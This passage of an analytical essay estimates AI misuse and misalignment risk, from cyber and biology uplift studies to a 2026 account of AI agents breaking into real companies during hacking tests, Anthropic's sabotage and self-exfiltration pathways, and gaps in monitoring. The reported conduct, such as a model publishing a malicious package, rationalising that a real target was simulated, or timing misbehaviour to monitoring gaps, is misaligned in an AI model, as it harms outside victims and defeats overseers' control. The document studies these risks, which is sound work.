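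Finally, a computer combines the estimates by simulation, much as Carlsmith did with his premises. Each round draws all its values from a single expert's ranges, so one person's high estimates stay together. This avoids some of the error that comes from treating related estimates as independent.

### What the simulations gave

When the simulated experts assessed the ransom gangs, 90% of the results for the best models of October 2025 lay between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year. The most likely value was $103 million. This is not comparable with the baseline of $102 million, which is a product of best guesses, because $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. A fairer comparison is with a future model that can solve every task in both benchmarks. For that model, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion, and the peak was $196 million.

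Expected damage rose with AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransom attacks on large firms, because the simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of 2025 would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the fall is an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower than the baseline's and so cut off the high values that pull up an average.

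In the scenario that both assessed, the human specialists expected much more uplift than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as much. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are more useful for locating disagreements, since two people who disagree about the total can find which parameter they disagree about.

### Which input matters most

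In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. AI then raises all four inputs. The last column shows what the yearly damage would be if AI raised every input except the one in that row.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Rise | Damage if this input stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5× | $400 million |
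| Attempts per attacker | 20 | 40 | 2× | $300 million |
| Chance of success | 2% | 8% | 4× | $150 million |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.25 million | 1.25× | $480 million |
| Yearly damage | $40 million | $600 million | 15× | |

The chance of success matters most here. It can rise fourfold through small gains at several stages, because the gains multiply. If an attack has six stages that each work 52% of the time, about 2% of attempts succeed, and raising each stage to 66% brings this to about 8%. But if five stages always work and the sixth works 2% of the time, a model that can't help with the sixth provides no uplift. Across the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, the input that mattered most varied, but the number of attempts was never the main cause of a change.

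The input most worth studying may be the one that makes the damage estimate most uncertain, rather than the one that adds most to the damage. If AI is known to multiply the chance of success by between three and five, the yearly damage is between $450 million and $750 million. If instead the number of attackers with AI could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000, the damage is between $400 million and $4 billion. Murray and colleagues' specialists disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and less about probabilities.

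### Losses that are rare and very large

Multiplying averages works tolerably well for ransom attacks, which happen all the time and cost broadly similar amounts. It works badly for disasters. The model that Carpenter and colleagues borrow from insurance therefore treats how often disasters happen separately from how large they are. If N disasters happen in a period and the losses from them are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

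X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

In the simplest version, disasters arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and the expected yearly loss is λ times the average size of a loss. The $500 billion disaster in the earlier underwriting example, expected once in 50 years, has an expected yearly loss of $10 billion, the same as a hundred attacks a year that cost $100 million each. A year's records are enough to estimate the loss from the attacks. But there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, and the average recorded loss from disasters will then be zero. If one does happen in that time, the average will be $50 billion a year, five times the true figure.

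The average is even less stable when the size of a disaster varies widely. Suppose every disaster costs at least $1 billion, and the chance that one costs more than $z billion is 1/z^α. A smaller α makes huge losses more common. If α is greater than 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1) billion dollars.

| α | Chance that a disaster costs over $10 billion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2% | $3 billion |
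| 1.1 | 7.9% | $11 billion |
| 1.05 | 8.9% | $21 billion |
| 1 | 10% | Infinite |

The second and third rows describe worlds so similar that it would take roughly two thousand recorded disasters to tell them apart, yet one average is nearly double the other. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average is finite, which rules out the last row, but the averages in the rows above it are still unstable. They also warn against assuming that the worst loss on record is the worst possible, a mistake they call the Lucretius problem.

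Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their six-step method. Their experts give a range for the average damage per attack, but not for the damage a single exceptional attack could do. The method therefore probably underestimates the total harm when a few attacks cause most of it, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such attacks separately.

### How often a model gives a harmful answer

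The simulations also assume that criminals can get a model's full help. But developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a more complete calculation would multiply the uplift by the chance that criminals get past the refusal. That chance depends partly on how many times they try, because a model's answers vary at random and it may answer a request it refused before.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small models that anyone can download. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sent each request 10,000 times, 74% produced a harmful answer at least once. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

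Asking every question 10,000 times is expensive, so they also used importance sampling, a standard way of estimating the chance of rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers readily and collect a sample of its answers. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model is to produce it, compared with the copy:

estimated chance = average of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy), counting harmless answers as zero.

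If half of the copy's answers are harmful and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01%. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 answers. At that probability, 500 answers taken directly from the original model would have a 95% chance of including nothing harmful. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling.

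Such estimates matter because services receive so many requests. If the chance of a harmful answer is one in a million, a service that receives a million such requests a day will give about one harmful answer a day. But much else would have to happen before that answer caused harm. An automated judge rated the text, and nobody tested whether it would help a criminal. The person asking would have to recognize the one useful answer among thousands of refusals. A company could also notice somebody repeating a dangerous request, unless the model was running on that person's own computer. Rewording a request also changed the chance of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

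### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Concern about biological weapons grew when models began to beat specialists in written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post published by METR (2026) and written by one of the people who ran the largest laboratory trial. The trial tested whether a beginner could turn such knowledge into practical work.

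*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that stand in for making a virus. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the leading language models, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

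Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The models seem to have helped with some of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

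This is good evidence against a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but not against a moderate one. So few people finished the core tasks that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Participants said YouTube helped them more than any single model, perhaps because watching somebody handle cells teaches things that text cannot. The models also gave wrong answers that beginners would have had trouble spotting.

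On computer-based tasks the uplift was much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 6.9. The novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The sample was small and uneven. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people who could program did the longer tasks, usually one each. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so people who learn to use them better may gain more.

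The two studies are consistent if lack of knowledge was never the main obstacle for beginners. Models would then improve performance at the stages done on a screen, while manual skill would still limit the whole attempt. Real attackers would also face obstacles absent from Hong and colleagues' trial, which supplied a laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. But the models it tested are now more than a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them.

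In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how much a better trial result would change the danger. They asked for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial's result, which surprised most of them. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the people with models to finish the core tasks.

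Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of people without them did. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the risk, presumably because an outbreak also requires a pathogen that spreads and a person who wants to cause an outbreak or has a serious accident. They expected the success rate with models to reach just 11% by 2030. That may be too low, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores, though they overestimated the results of this trial.

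Defenders can use the same models to design tests, drugs and vaccines. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers get more from models than beginners do, because they ask better questions and notice mistakes. Most trained researchers work on useful things, so this favours defence. But it also makes a trained biologist with bad intentions more worrying than the novices in these trials. Defence is also limited by the months it takes to test and manufacture a vaccine, however quickly somebody designs it.

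### Hacking tests and real attacks

Results from hacking tests carry over to the real world more directly, because a model can do the whole job itself without any physical work. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Scores on public tests were already rising quickly. Cybench, one of the two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues use, consists of puzzles in the style of hacking competitions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, solved more than half.

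The other benchmark, BountyBench, is closer to real work. It asks models to detect, exploit or repair flaws in real software, drawn from bug bounty programs, which reward outsiders for reporting such flaws. The best score Murray and colleagues report is 12.5%, for an OpenAI model. The two benchmarks' scores come from different models, but they suggest that success at puzzles overstates what a model can do to real software. Both scores are more than a year old, and today's models are much more capable.

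A real attack also involves difficulties that neither benchmark covers. The tasks don't measure how well a model deceives employees, which is how many intrusions begin, and they include no defenders watching for an intruder. Such defenders could make a great difference. If an intrusion has ten stages and defenders have a one-in-five chance of catching it at each, an attacker who would otherwise always succeed gets through only 11% of the time. The benchmarks also don't measure how well models avoid detection. Models may be better at this than human intruders, or they may be rather clumsy, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

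Cost may not stop many attackers. If the computing for one attempt cost $150 (an invented figure) and only one attempt in a hundred worked, each success would take $15,000 of computing. That is less than a tenth of the average ransom income that Murray and colleagues assume for a successful attack. Gangs would still need a model that did not refuse, and a way to collect the money without getting caught.

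The simulated experts estimated that the models of October 2025 could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated break-ins in attacks on large infrastructure, but that a model able to solve every benchmark task would. If Anthropic is right about the leap in ability, the best models of 2026 are closer to that level than those of 2025 were.

Murray and colleagues left defenders' use of AI out of their calculations because they expected attackers to adopt it faster. Anthropic tried to reverse that order by giving Mythos Preview first to selected organizations so they could secure their software. This helps most if the models are good at finding flaws, since a defender who finds a flaw can repair it for everyone. Skill at exploiting flaws helps attackers more than defenders, though defenders can also use it to learn which repairs are urgent.

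A fix also protects only those who install it. A software company with its own security team may do so within hours, while a small hospital may take months, and averages don't show this difference. In the invented example, defenders would have to cut an attack's chance of success from 8% to about 0.5% to cancel the whole effect of AI. Large firms might manage that with the help of the same models, but attackers would then have more reason to attack small hospitals instead.

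## How dangerous present models are on their own account

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, but in 2026 language models broke into real companies' computers without anyone intending it, during tests of their hacking ability. The break-ins were nowhere near a catastrophe, but they affect estimates of the danger because developers had not foreseen them and because Anthropic cited them when it raised its rating of the danger from its own models.

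### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, when it reported the break-in at Hugging Face. Its agents had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three more break-ins. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in transcripts the search had missed.

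In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew.

| Model | What it did | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and downloaded user data | Recognized that the company was real, and carried on |
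| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database | Said that it was in a simulation, and carried on |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
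| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it tried to abort the task and could not | Not yet investigated in depth |

In July Anthropic judged the three cases it then knew of to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The instructions had described everything as simulated, so the models arguably had good reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar interprets both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents mainly as containment failures. On that view, the main remedy is to isolate the tests properly.

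In September Anthropic withdrew its first judgement, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the system was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence without the preceding steps, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had read the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and that it was reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

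Results were mixed for the other two models that Anthropic studied in depth. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns with clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model had stopped on its own in the original run but continued in most reruns, so its good behaviour was partly luck.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute had given the access deliberately, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what happened. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

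Anthropic considers its four incidents serious but sees no new kind of misalignment in them. In each run, a single copy of a model kept working on its assigned task, and the investigators found no coordination with other agents, no goal beyond the task and no attempt to hide. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the OpenAI break-in as the sort of small, visible failure they expected. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's account of training will find this less reassuring, because they think the trouble starts with agents that persist at a task whatever gets in the way. Both readings fit the facts, but they differ over what the same persistence would lead to in a far more capable model.

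Newer models do better, though it is hard to say how much. When Anthropic recreated the test in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better towards real targets. However, Mythos 5 had made the same statement when it was false.

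Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its checks before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one but expects other gaps in its testing remain.

### Eight pathways to a catastrophe

A break-in shows that a model can misbehave, but not how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic has tried to estimate that likelihood since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic gives its reasoning most fully in its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report covers the company's models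 as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

The assessment concerns a model that works inside an organization and uses its access to tamper with systems or decisions there. Anthropic lists eight ways this could make a later disaster more likely.

| What the model would undermine | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Doing deliberately weak work across many projects; sabotaging particular ones |
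| Later models | Hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to use; corrupting training data |
| The company's control | Copying itself to outside computers; running unnoticed on the company's own |
| Other institutions | Interfering with research at other AI developers; interfering with decisions in major governments |

Most of these would not kill anyone directly. A model that spoiled an alignment experiment in 2026 would cause harm years later, if developers relied on the result when they built a stronger model. Anthropic's rating is therefore not an estimate of p(doom), and it leaves out dangers that will first appear in future models.

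Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. The known kind is misbehaviour that the company has reason to think exists, such as the recklessness in the break-ins. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, so it ought to show up in testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular circumstances, which tests might never reproduce. For each kind,

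risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent,

and the total is the sum of the three results. Anthropic fills in the factors with words instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
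| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with chance | Low |

The kind of misalignment least likely to exist can contribute the most risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose known misalignment certainly exists, would do 5 units of harm, and gets past the safeguards 20% of the time, so it contributes 1 unit of risk. Context-dependent misalignment has a 10% chance of existing, would do 100 units of harm, and also gets past the safeguards 20% of the time, so it contributes 2 units. Pervasive misalignment has only a 1% chance of existing, but it would do 1,000 units of harm and gets past the safeguards 40% of the time, so it contributes 4 of the total 7 units.

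In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that safeguards would help much against pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. Every check would already have missed it, so he thinks Anthropic would probably fail to contain it too. He also questions the distinction between this and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, because the triggering context could simply be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

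The formula covers only the eight pathways, and only misalignment that arises by accident. Anthropic argues separately that the risks from other pathways and from somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model are both low. Mowshowitz finds the claim about other pathways unconvincing, because a company's good answers to eight dangers it has thought about are weak evidence about any it has missed. He adds that Anthropic's pathways mostly involve deliberate sabotage, while much of the harm in the events at OpenAI was a by-product of agents trying to raise a score.

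### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low". It still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but trusted them less. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic again attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" from hacking tests.

None of the break-ins followed any of the eight pathways to a catastrophe. They mattered because they exposed a gap in Anthropic's knowledge of its own models. Anthropic also retroactively changed its rating for February to "low", although the February models had not become more dangerous since.

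Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" risk from "low" or "medium". Without a number, nobody can tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, or judge later whether the rating was right. He would have leaned towards "medium". He found several of the arguments weaker than he had expected, which left him slightly less confident that the risk was low, though he praised Anthropic for disclosing so much that it could have kept private.

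### What finding nothing shows

Most of Anthropic's argument depends on its claim that present models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to oversee them. In its tests, models are poor at complex reasoning that they do not write down, at disguising their actions and at choosing only the safest moments to misbehave. If models cannot hide what they are doing, severe misalignment would probably have left traces, so the absence of traces is reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without this one.

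The effect can be calculated. Suppose that, before looking, people give a 10% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment. Let d be the chance that their checks would reveal it if it existed, and assume that the checks never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that remains is

0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9).

| Chance that checks would reveal it | Chance of hidden misalignment after finding nothing |
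|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

A clean result cuts the estimated danger by a factor of nine if the checks are good, but barely changes it if they are poor. In the invented example of the three kinds, raising the chance of pervasive misalignment from 1% to 7% would raise the total risk from 7 units to 31. A break-in that did limited damage can therefore reasonably increase an estimate of catastrophic risk, because it lowers confidence in the checks and makes every earlier clean result weaker evidence of safety.

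The final estimate also depends on the starting figure. Someone who started at 50%, because they expect training to produce misaligned models, would still be at 9% after a clean result from the good checks and at 41% after one from the poor checks. People who disagree about training can therefore see the same clean result and still have very different estimates.

More checks help if they fail for different reasons. Five independent checks that each have a 30% chance of success would together reduce the danger to 1.8%. But a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass all five for the same reason, and the danger would stay near 7%. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts. The researchers could not confidently rule out that the models had recognized the simulations as tests.

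When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results can conceal a danger or exaggerate one. The model might behave well because it thinks people are watching, or badly because it thinks nothing is real. Mythos 5 behaved badly for the second reason while it was connected to the real internet.

Measuring d is difficult because a model that could hide its aims might also hide how good it is at hiding them. One way around this is to plant a fault and see whether the checks find it. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models, and their misbehaviour was not subtle, which suggests that its checks would catch something similar in an ordinary model. The Hugging Face break-in made the company less sure of this. Planting faults measures the detection rate only for faults that resemble the planted ones.

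Monitoring of models at work is meant to catch what tests miss. Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that the company would probably notice at least one of them, and that staff would then act. This argument holds if every attempt carries its own risk of discovery, but not if a model can predict where monitoring is weak and act only there. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring has gaps, and that a model that understood its situation well enough could in principle predict some of them.

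Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's case assumes it would notice serious misbehaviour, yet it learned of the break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case of similar severity. This search was much better, but because it targeted internet access, it reveals little about sabotage that would not need any. Anthropic also found that its newest blocking monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents, while another type of monitor would have missed the worst incident.

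### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In October, METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

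If a model is rated safe because it has no harmful aims, the rating may also hold for a somewhat more capable successor with the same training. The July assessment relied instead on limited ability to carry out a harmful plan, and each gain in ability weakens that protection. The assessment is therefore weak evidence about the models that Anthropic released in November.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by Bengio, also based its assessment on models' limited abilities. It concluded in February that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. It also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The experts finished the report before any of the break-ins became public. The break-ins are better evidence of what models are inclined to do than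 of whether they could permanently escape human control.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR had already examined the same danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR then asked whether the agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge or permission.

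METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions agents can take, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. A motive here need not involve hostility or a long-term plan. An agent might take extra computing power just because it would help finish a task.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude, to study whether it would have the opportunity to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says this kind of exercise exposed several new weaknesses in its monitoring, none as severe as those it already knew about. He first took this as good news, then changed his mind because it meant the company already knew of worse ones.

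METR concluded that AI agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. That is, an agent might have started extra copies of itself, but would have struggled to keep them running once the company investigated and tried to shut them down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

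These findings are compatible with a low risk of catastrophe. METR assessed whether a rogue deployment could begin, and its answer, "plausibly", doesn't give a probability. Anthropic estimated the harm that would remain after its safeguards had worked. A rogue deployment that engineers discovered and stopped the next day would fully support METR's conclusion but add little to Anthropic's estimate. The two assessments would conflict only if rogue deployments became hard to remove.

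### Evaluators' dependence on the companies

Nearly all the detailed evidence about internal models comes from the companies or from evaluators to whom the companies gave access. The terms of METR's access have varied from one assessment to the next.

| METR's assessment | What METR could use | What the companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February–March 2026 | Internal models and private information | Redact their own information or withdraw silently, but not block the public report |
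| Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto publication or redact, though Anthropic did neither |
| Anthropic's speed of research, November 2026 | Extensive private data | Redact private information, though METR could say so |

METR acknowledges the drawbacks of this. In the study of four companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it was slow to challenge redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Any participant could withdraw without public disclosure, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic judged that publishing it could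 help other developers move faster.

Such limits weaken the evidence that a favourable review provides. A reader has to consider both whether the evaluator would have noticed a problem and whether the public would then have heard about it. If the first chance is 90% and the second is 50%, again using invented figures, the chance that the public would learn of a problem is 45%. A clean public review then lowers a 10% probability of danger only to about 6%, while an evaluator who found nothing can privately lower it to about 1%.

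Anthropic has since given METR more access. From 15 October, six METR staff have been able to use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as its own risk team does (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). A Japanese account, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

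Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that closer access does not make METR a real check. METR has few staff for the job, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally could not audit somebody they had lived with or dated. Amodei had instead compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks, but those supervisors have government backing and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

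The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, but it does not show that METR's findings are too lenient, since METR published a sharply critical review under the least favourable terms in the table. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed, and later published evidence against its own first explanation. So far, however, how much outsiders learn about the most capable models has depended on how much the companies are willing to tell them.

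## Whether capabilities will outrun the ability to respond

Much of the disagreement about the danger concerns how much time people will have to respond. Developers need months to find out what is wrong with a model, and governments and hospitals need years to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to provide that time in the wider economy. It may not do so inside the AI companies, which immediately use new models to help build the next ones.

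The danger depends on how fast capabilities grow compared with how fast people can respond. Suppose the faults in each generation of models take nine months to find and fix. If generations are a year apart, developers finish with three months to spare. If generations are six months apart, developers fall three months further behind with each one, and after two years they are a year behind. They could keep up if AI helped them make the repairs one and a half times as fast.

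The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gives a rough idea of how much the speed of progress matters. Its median probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Suppose two people accept both figures and disagree only about speed. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and slow progress the rest, gets a total of 4%, while someone who gives rapid progress 75% gets 8%.

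Medians do not strictly combine this way. Three panellists might respectively answer 0%, 2% and 5% for slow progress, and 10%, 30% and 5% for rapid progress. Their medians would also be 2% and 10%, so the same calculation would give 6% at even odds. But their individual overall estimates would be 5%, 16% and 5%, with a median of 5%.

### How fast the models are improving

The most detailed evidence on speed is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5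 to 2.8.

METR's overall estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it is unsure of this and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders can see why the speed might have doubled but have to trust METR's judgement that it probably has.

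Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and often an automatic check, but much important work has neither. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which rates tasks by how long people take to do them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart showed the length of task that the best models could complete doubling every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

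The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, which people have to judge. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

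This is strong evidence that progress extends beyond mathematics and code, but weaker evidence about judgement, because a freelancer's client has already decided what to make. The jump may also exaggerate how suddenly ability grew. If most of the projects are about equally hard, the score will barely move until agents approach that difficulty, then climb steeply as they pass it.

The sharpest change is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before developers train it further to reason and answer questions. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code and published the loss as log-perplexity, the logarithm of roughly how many equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year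 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, it falls more in nine months (0.12) than it did in the three years before February 2026 (0.07).

Broader measures of ability show no matching break. To explain this, METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, the small pieces of text they produce one after another. A model could then become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much on long tasks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation in Swedish. METR offers it only as a hypothesis, but the mismatch is a good reason not to treat the sevenfold figure as sevenfold growth in what models can do.

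### Whether AI is causing the speed-up

The acceleration could reinforce itself if AI is causing it, but may soon level off if the cause is something else. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

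In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a less alarming cause, which is that Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from the same kind of training. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not rise that year, but it rose by a similar amount in late 2025. The best models in the industry are not improving at four times the original rate, as they would be if the frontier's rate of improvement had doubled twice.

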